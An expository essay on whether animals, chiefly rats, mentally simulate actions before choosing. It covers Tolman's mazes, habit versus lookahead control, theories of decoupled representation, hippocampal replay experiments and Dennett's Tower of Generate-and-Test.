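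The rule compares only the actions that something else supplies. Even when an experimenter builds a fork, a rat may do something other than take one of the branches. Tolman and colleagues mention that Lashley saw rats climb out of an alley in his maze and run directly towards the food box. Outside a maze, nobody supplies a list of actions, and an agent that considered every possible movement would never finish.

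This gets worse the further ahead the rat looks. The maze that Tolman and Honzik used had 14 T-shaped units, which allow 2¹⁴, or 16,384, sequences of left and right turns. A rat that checked ten complete sequences a second would think for about 27 minutes before moving. If it dropped every sequence at the first blind alley, it would have to check at most 28 turns, two at each unit. The agent therefore needs a good search method as well as a map and a decision rule.

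An animal can also save effort by acting from habit, when a habit will do, instead of looking ahead. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain runs lookahead alongside a habit system based on cached values, and follows whichever gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. Early in training this is usually lookahead, because it makes better use of limited experience. Cached values become reliable with practice, while lookahead keeps some error because the brain has to approximate long calculations and each further step adds noise. Control therefore tends to pass to habit, sooner for actions many steps from the reward than for actions close to it.

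This lets the theory account for Guthrie's wrong acts. Spoiling the food away from the lever changes neither the cached value of pressing nor the confidence in that value. A well-practised rat may then press for food it dislikes, even though lookahead would have stopped it from pressing had lookahead been in control. The proposal also predicts that rats will keep using lookahead for longer when they must learn about several actions and foods, which may be why extensively trained rats in Colwill and Rescorla's experiments still responded to devaluation. But experiments on overtraining give only mixed support to its central prediction, that long practice produces habits.

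Comparing the two uncertainties as Daw and colleagues describe also poses a practical problem, because the brain seems to need an answer from lookahead before it can decide whether to rely on that answer, and by then it has already spent the time. Mehdi Keramati and colleagues suggested in 2011 that an agent should look ahead only when the expected improvement in its choice is worth more than the time lookahead takes.

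Suppose a rat back at the junction thinks there is an even chance that the block has closed path 2. Path 2 is worth 0.590 if it is open and nothing if it is closed, or 0.295 on average, so without further thought the rat should take path 3, which is worth 0.430. Thinking it through would tell the rat whether path 2 is open. Half the time it would be, and the rat would gain 0.160 by switching to it. Otherwise the rat would take path 3 anyway. Thinking therefore gains the rat 0.080 on average. If the rat would lose more than that by delaying, it should take path 3 at once.

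Working out that figure also takes time, and the rat could ask whether it was worth doing. An agent that tried to settle every such question by calculating further would never leave the junction, so a fixed limit or a habit has to end the deliberation.

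## Representations that are not tied to one response

A cockroach runs when hairs on its body detect the puff of air that a striking toad pushes ahead of it. Guthrie's objection that Tolman left the rat buried in thought could not apply to the cockroach, because no further step is needed to turn what it detects into action. In *Thought in a Hostile World*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny (2003) tried to explain how evolution could get from this kind of response to something like belief, which an animal can have without acting on it.

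Sterelny calls the cockroach's arrangement a detection system, which links one cue to one response. Browne, in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, gives the example of ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to the oleic acid that decaying corpses give off. Detection systems need few resources and work well in a transparent environment, where detectable cues reliably accompany the things that matter to the animal.

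They are also easy to exploit. Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015) describes fireflies that find mates by approaching the flashes of their own species. Predators produce the same flashes and eat the fireflies that come. Some ants attack any insect without the right chemical signals, so parasitic beetles mimic those signals and even the gestures that make ants hand over food. Sterelny calls an environment hostile when other organisms mislead an animal in this way.

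Robust tracking uses several cues for the same feature. Cuckoos lay their eggs in reed warblers' nests, and a warbler that judged eggs by colour alone would be easy to fool. According to Sterelny, warblers also respond to an egg's size and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. But they use all this evidence for only one decision, whether to reject the egg.

Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, discusses Sterelny's example of a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle. The monkey may hide, prepare to fight or just become more alert, depending on other circumstances. Sterelny calls this response breadth, and he counts a representation as decoupled when it has both response breadth and robust tracking. Stich (2004), in *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World*, quotes Sterelny's definition of decoupled representations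 as ones that track aspects of the world but "do not have the function of controlling particular behaviors".

### What enemies explain

Deception explains robust tracking better than it explains decoupling. A warbler deceived by cuckoos would benefit from better evidence, but the deception gives it no reason to use that evidence for a wider range of responses.

Sterelny's argument can partly fill this gap, because a state that guides many responses has to be more reliable than one that guides a single response. Suppose nine out of ten puffs of air are only wind. A cockroach that runs from all ten makes nine short, unnecessary runs and escapes one toad, so running every time is worthwhile. If it used the same signal to decide where to feed and sleep, the nine false alarms would do it much more harm. As *Decoupled Representation* (2005) explains, Sterelny allows that a single cue could in principle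 produce a decoupled representation, but thinks evolution is unlikely to produce one this way because single cues are too unreliable. Enemies that force an animal to check several cues therefore also make its information reliable enough for other uses.

According to Papineau, Sterelny suspects that truly decoupled representations may have appeared only when great apes began to keep track of one another's mental states. This would fit the argument well, since rivals that track mental states can deceive, and there are many possible ways to respond to them. Sterelny expects these changes only where the benefits of better control outweigh the drawbacks, so a species with cunning enemies may do well without beliefs.

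### Free from a response or free from a stimulus

"Decoupled" and similar words have two meanings in this literature. Sterelny uses them for a state that is not tied to a fixed response, while others use them for a state that an animal can have when nothing in front of the animal prompts it. An animal's state can meet either condition without meeting the other.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, distinguishes descriptive from directive representations. A grocery list is descriptive if it is an inventory that should match what someone has bought, and directive if it is a shopping list that their purchases should match. Millikan thinks that simpler representations are both at once, and names them after Doctor Dolittle's two-headed animal. A hen's food call means both that there is food here and that the chicks should come and eat. The call leads directly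 to their coming, so the chicks need not form a belief about food, consult a desire to eat and draw a conclusion.

Peter Gärdenfors (1995), in *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition*, classifies representations by whether they need a stimulus to trigger them. A cued representation stands for something in the present situation, or at least something in a recent situation triggers it. For example, a cat that hears crunching in a closet and expects a mouse has a cued representation. A detached representation needs no such trigger. His example is a chimpanzee that leaves a termite mound, breaks off a twig, strips its leaves and comes back to fish for termites. While away from the mound, the chimpanzee presumably represents a stick and its use, though no finished stick is in sight.

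The philosophers Andy Clark and Rick Grush describe emulators, circuits that predict the sensory results of a movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the emulator, which predicts the feedback before it arrives. This helps with the delay that Craik's gunner faced. Grush proposes that the same circuit produces imagery when it receives the copy but the muscles do not carry out the command. A person could then imagine reaching for a cup without reaching. Unlike a tide predictor, an emulator takes the agent's own actions as its input.

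| Kind of state | Free from a fixed response? | Free from the present stimulus? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection system | No | No |
| Decoupled representation (Sterelny) | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Pushmi-pullyu representation (Millikan) | No | Sometimes |
| Cued representation (Gärdenfors) | Sometimes | No |
| Detached representation (Gärdenfors) | Not by definition | Yes |
| Emulator during a movement | No | Only until feedback arrives |
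| Emulator offline (Grush) | Yes, if planning can use its output | Yes |

Honeybees may be able to represent something they can't currently perceive, yet use that representation for only one response. Millikan mentions evidence that a bee watching another bee's dance marks the position of nectar on an inner map. The mark can remain after the dance ends and before the bee sees any flowers. But if the bee only ever uses such marks to fly to the nectar, Millikan counts the mark as pushmi-pullyu, however good the map may be. Papineau describes an animal that sees a fruit tree and rests in its shade when hot or climbs it when hungry. This animal has a choice of responses, but it is responding to a tree it can currently see.

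### Why inner trial requires both freedoms

At the junction of the three-path maze, a rat that tests path 2 internally has to represent running down it and meeting the block. The rat has seen the block recently, so its representation of the block may be only cued, by Gärdenfors's definition. But it has not yet reached this block by path 2, so it can neither perceive nor remember doing so. It can represent that event only if its representations are not completely tied to the stimulus.

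The rat also has to represent the run without making it. If thinking of path 2 always sent the rat down path 2, it could test the path only by running it. A bee whose mark for nectar can only make it fly there likewise cannot consider the flight and decide to stay at home. Imagining a movement and performing it use some of the same brain areas, and Millikan cites the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod's suggestion that imagination may work by inhibiting the usual connections to the muscles.

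Gärdenfors quotes Craik's passage on the small-scale model and identifies an animal's "inner environment" with the system of all its detached representations. He adds that natural selection should keep the inner environment fairly accurate, because a monkey that imagines a branch where there is none will soon die. But if a representation of a branch can lead to jumping, resting or looking for fruit, something else has to select the action.

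Guthrie's gap between knowing and acting therefore arises because a representation is not tied to a fixed response. The hen's call has no such gap because its meaning includes what to do. A state that only describes the world is useless until the animal combines it with a goal, and Millikan concludes that an animal with purely descriptive states must already be capable of some practical inference. The advantage is that the animal can use what it has learned for a purpose it did not have at the time. Independence from the stimulus does not create the gap by itself, since the bee's mark can outlast the dance and still lead to only one response.

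### Many detectors or one representation

Response breadth comes in degrees, and Gärdenfors says the same of detachment. This makes it hard to say which animals have decoupled representations. Christensen (2009), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that such representations are ubiquitous among multicellular animals on Sterelny's definition, and that the definition fails to capture belief. Walmsley (2022) argues that Sterelny's account needs no major revision, but concedes that it gives few details about how simple control gradually becomes complex control.

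A difference of degree can still matter, but it helps to specify which state and which set of responses are in question. An animal might use its knowledge of a place to find food and shelter but be unable to use it to warn others. For inner trial, the animal must be able to represent the result of an action and then either perform the action or not. Counting its responses doesn't show whether it can do this. *Decoupled Representation* makes a similar point against Sterelny's remark that decoupling is "nothing but very broad-banded response". An animal could choose among many responses using only what is in front of it, or use long-term memory to choose between two.

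Many detection systems could also look like one decoupled representation. A vervet, for example, might have three detectors, for eagles that are distant, at middle distance and about to strike, each with its own response. Papineau credits this worry to Matteo Mameli and Peter Godfrey-Smith. Sterelny replies that the representation of an eagle as such is still not tied to any one response. That is true if the vervet has such a representation, but three separate detectors would produce the same behaviour without one.

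Frogs seem to work roughly this way. They use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from looming threats, and damage to the visual system can remove one ability and leave the others intact. Snakes may be similar. According to Gärdenfors, a snake strikes a mouse by sight or sensing heat, then tracks the wounded mouse by smell and finds its head by touch. Even if the mouse dies in front of the snake, the snake follows the scent trail to reach it.

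Papineau therefore prefers to call a representation decoupled if it leads to different responses when the animal has different motives. If a rat that hears a bell presses a lever when hungry but pulls a chain when thirsty, its representation of the bell is decoupled in this sense. A rat that had learned only a bond between bell and lever would press the lever whether it was hungry or not. Spence and Lippitt's rats met this criterion on their first test in the Y-maze.

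The criterion is better than counting responses, but a sceptic can still treat hunger as one more cue and say that the rat has a detector for "bell while hungry". On that account, an animal with 20 places to remember and five needs would require up to 100 links, one for each combination of place and need. If it instead stored what each place contains and combined that with its present need, it would have to remember only 20 facts. When a place changed, it could correct one fact instead of five links. A large enough set of detectors could match any fixed list of behaviours, but it would have no response to a combination that neither evolution nor learning had prepared it for.

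Even by Papineau's criterion, an animal may have a decoupled representation of the bell without having decoupled knowledge of what its actions do. Experiments by Anthony Dickinson and colleagues showed that rats stop pressing a lever if food arrives just as often without pressing. They keep pressing if a brief flash precedes the food that comes without pressing, apparently because they attribute that food to the flash. Sterelny objects that the rats showed this sensitivity only in pressing levers. Papineau agrees, and suggests that a rat's knowledge that pressing brings food may be only a disposition to press when hungry. This possibility is a serious difficulty for the view that rats test actions in an inner model, because a rat couldn't use such knowledge for anything else.

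### Thirst in place of preferences

Sterelny doubts that an animal with belief-like states must also have a store of preferences, even if beliefs are useless without goals. He thinks most animals manage with drives such as thirst and a built-in order of priority among them, and he asks what preferences about drinks would give an animal that thirst does not. Signals of need should be fairly trustworthy because the parts of a body gain nothing by deceiving one another, whereas enemies distort information about the outside world.

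Spurrett answers that signals inside the body can be ambiguous without any deception. Artificial sweeteners activate sugar receptors, and the nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. Even perfect signals would not determine what an animal should do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and each option has its own drawbacks and risks. Spurrett concludes that animals need a general sensitivity to the rewards of different actions, which need not involve representing goals. On this view, reasoning about means and ends consists of simulating the results of actions and judging those results with the same sensitivity to reward that the animal uses in ordinary life.

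An animal's present needs seem to be enough for it to evaluate actions in an inner model. A thirsty rat could simulate a route to water and find the result attractive because it is thirsty. Relying on present needs would also explain why rats often have to taste a devalued food again before they change their choices, since a rat with no stored preference to update would have to find out by tasting. Present needs are much less help in preparing for future ones, so food caching and tool saving are harder to explain this way.

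### Testing for a single stored fact

An experimenter can tell a decoupled state from many coupled ones by teaching an animal one fact and seeing how many behaviours change without further training. Suppose an animal finds one of its two burrows flooded, then goes somewhere it can't see either. It should head for the flooded burrow when thirsty and the dry one when tired. A general liking for the flooded burrow, or a general fear of it, could produce only one of these choices.

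A sceptic could still say that the animal formed two links when it saw the water, one for thirst and one for sleep. The experimenter could then teach the animal, in another place, to soften hard pellets in a bowl of water. If the animal afterwards carries a hard pellet to the flooded burrow, the trip cannot be explained by a link between the burrow and a response that the animal formed when it saw the flood. The animal may be chaining learned associations, but then it can at least use its association between the burrow and water for more than one purpose.

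The animal's mistakes would also help distinguish a single stored fact from separate links. If the burrow drains while it is away, an animal with a single stored fact should still go there to drink and avoid sleeping there. One visit should correct both errors. After the same visit, an animal with separate links might stop going there to drink but still refuse to sleep there.

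## Looking back and forth at a choice point, and what the hippocampus does then

Most evidence about inner trial comes from an animal's final choice, but rats at a fork often stop before choosing and turn towards one side and then the other, sometimes repeatedly. Karl Muenzinger, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, called this vicarious trial and error. The name suggests that looking down a path takes the place of a trial run along it.

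Tolman studied the behaviour with a jumping stand. A rat faced two doors and had to learn which of them led to food. Each door had a landing in front of it, so a rat that jumped to the wrong door could jump back and start again. Rats looked back and forth more, and learned sooner, when the doors were easy to tell apart (white and black) than when they were harder to tell apart (white and grey). The looking began at about the time they started to learn and declined once they had learned. With Geier and Levin, Tolman also found that better learners looked back and forth more.

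His explanation was that people in such experiments have been told what to look for, whereas a rat has to discover that brightness matters and that left and right do not. The rat notices a large difference in brightness sooner, and it looks back and forth while it is working out that brightness matters. Tolman and Minium tested this on six rats, which learned to tell white from black and then moved on to two harder problems with greys. At the start of each problem, the rats looked back and forth more when the difference was large. Once their performance had levelled off, they looked back and forth more when the difference was small, as people would.

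In mazes, however, another Berkeley researcher, Jackson, found that rats looked back and forth more at harder junctions, and that slower learners did so more than faster ones. Tolman replied that rats in mazes already expect the same path to lead to the same place, so they have no instructions to discover. This makes his explanation rather flexible, since it fits both more looking by bright rats in one apparatus and more looking by dull rats in another. The result with Minium supports it better, because the same animals showed both patterns.

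Tolman concluded that the rat was actively selecting and comparing stimuli, which is a claim about perception rather than simulation. The rat can see both doors on the jumping stand, so when it turns from one to the other, it may only be looking at them. Hesitation doesn't require even this kind of looking, since Tolman's schematic sowbug, which had no inner model, could turn back and forth between two attractive stimuli.

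Later work connects the behaviour more closely with uncertainty about where to go. Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Corrigendum*, describe a task in which rats met two choice points. The rats looked back and forth less at the first as they repeated a choice, and more at the second only after something unexpected happened in the task. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that rats with an intact hippocampus, a brain structure essential for memory, looked back and forth more before they had found a reward than afterwards. Damage to the hippocampus made rats choose less accurately in this task. It also reduced their looking before they had found the reward, according to *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors*. That paper cautions that the behaviour need not be identical to deliberation. Researchers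 have had to record from rats' brains to find out whether a hesitating rat is simulating anything.

### Reading a position from place cells

O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) complained that Tolman had used the notion of a map loosely, and proposed that the hippocampus contains one. Part of their evidence was the place cell, a hippocampal neuron that fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. On their theory, the map lets an animal approach or avoid places it cannot perceive.

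If many place cells are recorded at once, a researcher can work backwards from their firing to a position. The researcher first measures how fast each cell fires at each place as the rat moves around. For any later window of time, and with no prior assumption about where the rat is, the probability of each place is then given by

P(place | spikes) ∝ ∏ *f*ᵢ(place)^*n*ᵢ × exp(−τ Σ *f*ᵢ(place))

where *f*ᵢ is the usual firing rate of cell *i* at that place, *n*ᵢ is the number of times it fired in the window and τ is the window's length. The formula assumes that cells fire independently and at random around their usual rates.

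Suppose a maze has a stem and two arms, with one cell for each. Each cell fires 10 times a second in its own place and once a second elsewhere. The three rates add up to 12 in each place, so the second factor is the same for all three places and drops out. A rat stands on the stem, and in a brief window the stem cell fires once, the left cell twice and the right cell not at all.

| Place | Weight | Probability |
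|---|---|---|
| Stem | 10 × 1² = 10 | 9% |
| Left arm | 1 × 10² = 100 | 90% |
| Right arm | 1 × 1² = 1 | 1% |

The rat is on the stem, but the decoded position is in the left arm. Researchers take such a mismatch as a sign that the hippocampus is representing a place other than where the rat is. However, the calculation can only produce places from its list, so it would give a place in the maze even if the activity stood for something else, such as a direction.

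The position decoded from a rat's place cells can differ from its actual position in two main ways. While the rat moves, its hippocampus shows a theta rhythm of about eight cycles a second, and the decoded position can sweep ahead of the animal within a cycle. When the rat pauses or sleeps, the hippocampus produces sharp-wave ripples, which are bursts of fast activity lasting less than about a tenth of a second. During many ripples, place cells fire in the order of a route but much faster than the rat could run it. This is called replay if the rat has travelled the route before, and preplay if it has not.

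### Sweeps that alternate between left and right

In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that place-cell activity swept ahead of rats at a choice point, along one possible path and then the other. The sweeps accompanied the head movements that Muenzinger had described, which gave researchers reason to think that a hesitating rat is doing more than looking. But Johnson and Redish did not investigate whether the left and right sweeps came in any regular order, as Nautilus' *In brain waves scientists see neurons juggle possible futures* notes. It also proved difficult to predict a rat's choice from the sweeps.

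In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,756 cells from 12 rats that had to alternate between the left and right arms of a maze. As a rat approached the fork, its place cells often represented one arm during one theta cycle and the other arm during the next, switching about every 125 milliseconds. The switching occurred while rats were running fast and not moving their heads from side to side, so it did not depend on visible hesitation. Individual cells were more likely to fire only on every other theta cycle when the rat was approaching the fork than when it was coming back. The decoded activity did not reliably predict which way the rat would go.

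That failure does not rule out that the rat is comparing options, because comparing two arms requires representing both, including the one the rat will reject. But if the alternation helps the rat choose, it should weaken or disappear where there is no choice to make.

The left-right alternation in the hippocampus does not seem to depend on the rat having a choice to make. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, analysed recordings that Vollan and colleagues published in 2025. The alternation also occurred on return trips, when the correct choice was always the same, and at corners where the rat could turn only one way. Activity in the medial entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus, alternated in step with it and came slightly earlier. In that region, sweeps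 alternate between left and right even when an animal is exploring open ground, and they also occur during sleep.

Before analysing these recordings, Nakano and colleagues had simulated a rat in a T-maze. The simulated input pointed 20 degrees to the left of the rat's heading on one cycle and 20 degrees to the right on the next, regardless of the walls. When they decoded the simulated place cells in the standard way, the alternating directions looked like sweeps down the left and right arms, even though the simulated rat had not considered either arm. Alternation could still play a role in planning, since a brain might use a general scanning process to examine its options when it has any. But alternation alone is now poor evidence that a rat is deliberating.

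### Replay before a journey

Replay offers better evidence of planning, at least in one experiment. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded up to 250 cells at once in four rats. The rats searched an arena two metres square with 36 wells in the floor. On each trial, a rat had to find liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well, then return to a home well for more. A different well served as home each day. For the first 19 trials of a day, the unpredictable well was different every time, so each trip home was a new combination of start and goal for the rat.

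When the rats paused, the decoded position often moved between 40 centimetres and two metres across the arena in about a tenth of a second. Sequences that began away from home ended at the home well more often than at any other. They also resembled the path the rat was about to take more than the one it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. The rats did not tend to face the way they were about to go, so the sequences did not simply reflect what was in front of them. When a rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences matched that path instead, and the home well appeared in them less.

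This is quite close to Craik's proposal, since a brief process inside the animal runs through a route before the animal follows it. But the rat could have produced the sequence after deciding where to go. Pfeiffer and Foster also note that they could not tell whether such sequences can find the best route around barriers, the kind of problem Tolman's rats faced in the three-path maze.

The home well was both the rat's next destination and the place where it had most reliably found chocolate. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) separated these two roles in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*. Only one of the eight arms in their maze gave a large reward at any time. Four rats had to find that arm, keep returning to it until it had given 4 to 15 rewards, and search again when the reward moved. Before each choice, the rat had to wait at a central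 port for 2 to 20 seconds, which left plenty of time for replay.

The rats mostly replayed places they were not about to visit. Before a choice, while they were searching, about 20 per cent of their replay of distant places was of the arm that had held the previous reward, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected if replay were spread evenly over the eight arms. Only two of the four rats replayed the arm they were about to enter more often than chance, and only slightly; on many trials that arm was not replayed. The rats also replayed arms more often if they had not visited them recently. They replayed the current goal more as they collected more rewards there, which suggests that past reward partly explains why the home well was prominent in Pfeiffer and Foster's results.

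Rats that had just replayed the old goal were neither more nor less likely to go there, so the replay does not seem to have warned them off it. Nor did rats make mistakes because they had failed to replay the correct arm. Replay of the current goal was about as common before errors as before correct choices in three rats, and more common before errors in the fourth. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay maintains memories of places that may matter later.

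Past reward does not explain everything Pfeiffer and Foster saw, because the sequences they recorded also matched trips to places other than home. Their rats also had to put together a new route across open ground, while Gillespie's rats knew all eight arms well and only had to remember which one currently held a reward. Replay may contribute more to a choice when the rat has to work out a route, but neither experiment tested this directly.

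### Preplay of an arm the rat has only seen

If replay is a form of memory, it should be limited to places that the rat has visited. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015) let four rats run along the stem of a T-shaped track while a see-through barrier kept them out of both arms. Each rat watched an experimenter put food in one arm, then rested for at least an hour. Later the researchers removed the barrier and the rats ran along both arms. The researchers noted the order in which 212 cells fired along each arm and looked for the same order in the recordings from the earlier rest period.

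The sequence for the baited arm appeared in 120 of 1,628 bursts of activity, or 7.4 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent expected by chance. The figures for the other arm were 4.4 and 4.2 per cent. So seeing food in an arm made the sequence that later occurred there more common before the rat had ever entered that arm.

It is not clear that the rats were imagining the trip. Reviewers told Ólafsdóttir and colleagues that the effects were small and that their original title, which included the phrase "desired paths", might be an overstatement. They also pointed out that sequences ran away from the end of the arm as often as towards it, which is odd if the rat was planning to fetch the food. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues changed the title and confirmed the main result with a different decoding method. Earlier experiments by Dragoi and Tonegawa had found preplay of places that rats had not even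 seen, so the hippocampus may have a stock of ready-made sequences that it attaches to places later. If so, a sequence might not yet have represented the arm when it appeared, but that alone would not explain the preference for the baited arm.

All four rats first turned towards the arm where the food had been, but they had already preferred that side while the food was on display, so the preplay may not have influenced their choice. *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* (2025) reports that place cells produced orderly sequences for a new detour as early as a rat's first lap on it. This timing is compatible with preplay of the detour and suggests that the rat used the sequence to pick a route, but does not establish it.

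### Interrupting the sequences

A correlation between a sequence and a choice cannot show that one causes the other. Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, tested for a causal link by cutting ripples short while rats learned a W-shaped track. Whenever a computer detected a ripple, it triggered an electrical pulse that ended the ripple within 25 milliseconds of its start. Some control rats received the pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds later, and others received none.

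To earn rewards, the rats had to visit the centre arm, the left arm, the centre again and then the right arm. From either outer arm, the correct move was always back to the centre, and the six rats without normal ripples learned this as well as the eight controls did. From the centre, a rat had to remember which outer arm it had last visited and choose the other. All six learned this part more slowly than any control, although their place cells still signalled position normally. Ripples therefore contribute to choices that depend on memory. But the rats may have had trouble remembering the last arm or learning the rule, rather than trying out the next arm internally.

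Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, found no such impairment in rats that had already learned the rules of their tasks. In one task, rats visited four of eight arms and then had to find the other four. They made no mistakes on 68 per cent of trials with disrupted ripples, 73 per cent with delayed pulses and 72 per cent with no pulses. In another, they had to learn four new rewarded arms each day, and by the end of a session they needed about 4.4 visits to collect the four rewards whether or not their ripples were disrupted. A third task also showed no impairment. The 68 per cent estimate has a margin of roughly ten points either way, so a modest effect is possible, but these rats could still choose well without normal ripples.

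Deceuninck and Kloosterman suggest that waking ripples affect memory over hours or longer and do little for the next choice. In a 2026 experiment with four rats, *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, disrupting ripples during rest after a learning session interfered with unusually fast learning, which points to a similar role for those ripples. But Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, found that replay can occur without a ripple, so a computer that disrupts activity only when it detects a ripple will miss some replay.

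A better test would leave the cells firing and disturb only their order. *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* (2026) describes recent experiments of roughly this kind. Replay sequences were necessary for flexible navigation on a board with hidden rewards. Removing theta sequences and the order of replay, while the neurons stayed active, did not impair the simpler task of associating a context with a response. We would expect these results if sequences help an animal work out routes. The paper also reports that suppressing the hippocampus while rats were deciding impaired choices that depended on positions in the surroundings. This is weaker evidence for inner trial, because suppression removes the map itself as well as any use of it to test an action.

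### From representing an arm to rejecting it

A rat's hippocampus can almost certainly represent places where the rat is not. It is less clear whether it represents them as options, because sweeps alternate even where the rat has only one way to go, and replay covers many places the rat has no immediate reason to visit.

There is even less evidence that the rat evaluates what it represents. Place cells indicate where a path leads, and some other part of the brain would presumably have to judge how good that place is. In an experiment by Shin and others, which Gillespie and colleagues cite, activity in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex was more closely coordinated when rats replayed the route they were about to take. The prefrontal cortex might have been judging the route, or preparing to follow a decision already made. Gillespie and colleagues know of no evidence that other brain regions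 pick out the few replays relevant to a choice from the many that are not.

*Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that while a rat was still on the shared stem, slower patterns of activity in both regions predicted which arm it would choose well above chance. These patterns could reflect the decision without having contributed to it. The closest thing to an observed rejection of an imagined action is a 2017 finding by Wu and colleagues that rats replayed a place associated with something unpleasant before avoiding it. But the rats may have both replayed the place and avoided it because they were already afraid of it.

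An experimenter could test whether a rat uses replay to assess an arm of the maze by blocking replay of that arm only. If it does, blocking replay should make the rat less likely to enter the arm when it contains food and more likely to enter when it would get a shock there.

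## Dennett's Tower of Generate-and-Test

To reject one arm of a maze without entering it, a rat needs something inside it that can rule out options. Dennett thought every intelligent creature must contain something of this kind. He reached this view by defending the law of effect, the principle that rewarded responses recur. Thorndike had applied the law only to responses an animal makes. Dennett published his defence in 1975 as "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away" and reprinted it in *Brainstorms* (1978).

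### Why intelligence needs selection somewhere

Psychologists have to explain how people know what they want and act sensibly to get it, which economists can simply assume. An explanation that puts a clever agent in the brain, or a clever designer behind it, assumes the intelligence it should explain. Darwin's theory avoids this circularity in biology because it explains a well-designed wing by variation and survival, neither of which requires understanding. The law of effect explains behaviour in the same way. An animal produces more or less arbitrary responses, and rewards make the useful ones recur. Dennett thinks this is why behaviourists held on to the law for so long, even when they had to invent a curiosity drive to explain latent learning.

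He also argues that learning always involves generate-and-test. Suppose a system learns, and so ends up with a design it did not have before. The information that distinguishes the new design from all others must come from somewhere. If a programmer supplied all of it, the system did not redesign itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, as a tadpole's design guarantees a frog's, the real design work happened earlier. Otherwise some of the information came from an arbitrary source, either random activity inside the system or whatever happened to turn up outside it. For the new design to be better more often than chance would allow, the system must be able to use information it already has to reject bad contributions.

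Dennett admits that this argument is sketchy, and its last step seems too strong. The people who set the pins on Kelvin's tide predictor calculated the settings from a record of past tides, rather than trying out settings and discarding the bad ones. Dennett could reply that inventing the method of calculation took generate-and-test. But then the argument shows only that selection occurs somewhere in a learner's history, not in every act of learning.

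### The inner environment

Dennett calls an animal that learns by the law of effect a Skinnerian creature, after B. F. Skinner. Such an animal can learn about an action only after performing it, because an action it has merely prepared has no effects on the world that could reward or punish the animal.

Dennett's solution is a second source of feedback inside the animal, which he calls an inner environment. This is any region of the brain that responds to possible actions and makes some of them more likely. Mutations might produce several such regions, some favouring harmful actions, some making no difference, and a few happening to favour mostly useful ones. Natural selection will keep the last kind, without any understanding of why those actions are useful. Pain already substitutes for death in much the same way, because an animal that gets hurt can stop doing what hurt it and live.

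The sorting is mechanical, so it can respond only to physical features of brain activity. Dennett infers that these features must correspond fairly reliably to what the activity would make the animal do. If the brain activity that prepares an animal to jump had nothing in common from one occasion to the next, no mechanism could learn to block it.

The advantage of this arrangement, in a phrase Dennett quotes from the philosopher Karl Popper, is that it "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Godfrey-Smith traces the phrase to a lecture Popper gave in Cambridge in 1977, but Popper had presumably used it earlier, since Dennett quoted it in 1975. Others had also proposed that selection lies behind all adaptive change. Godfrey-Smith credits the psychologist Donald Campbell, who defended the idea in a 1974 essay for a volume on Popper's philosophy. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had described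 a similar series of steps in 1973, as Dennett (1995) acknowledges in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*.

### Four creatures at a frozen pond

In that book and another a year later, Dennett arranged his creatures in a tower with four floors. Suppose an animal comes to a frozen pond with food on the far bank, and the ice is too thin to hold it.

A Darwinian creature has a fixed, inherited response to ice. Some members of the species walk onto it and others go round. Those that walk onto it tend to drown before they breed, so after many generations most of the survivors go round, although no individual has learned anything.

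A Skinnerian creature can change its behaviour during its life. If it walks onto the ice, falls through and scrambles out, it is less likely to walk onto the ice again.

A Popperian creature may have seen a branch fall through the ice that morning. When it considers walking across, its inner environment uses this information to reject the idea, and the animal goes around the ice without falling in.

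A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also has tools that others designed. Gregory observed that a pair of scissors is a product of intelligence and also makes its user more capable. Dennett thought words did this more than any other tool. Someone from a lakeside village may know a local rule about how thick ice has to be and carry a pole to test the ice. The rule helps the person judge the options, which now include testing the ice with the pole. People belong on all four floors of the tower, since we also have inherited responses and learn from rewards.

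A little arithmetic shows what the Popperian creature gains. Suppose there are five places to cross, the ice holds at only one of them, and one fall in five is fatal. An animal that tries the places in random order, without repeating any, may fall between zero and four times before it gets across. Its chance of surviving is

(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴) / 5 = 0.67

If the creature's inner environment correctly rules out three of the four bad places, only two places are left, and its chance rises to (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.90. If the creature instead sets aside three places at random and returns to them only after the other two have failed, it is still trying the places in random order, so its chance is again 0.67. Dennett therefore insists that the inner environment must contain a good deal of information about the outer one.

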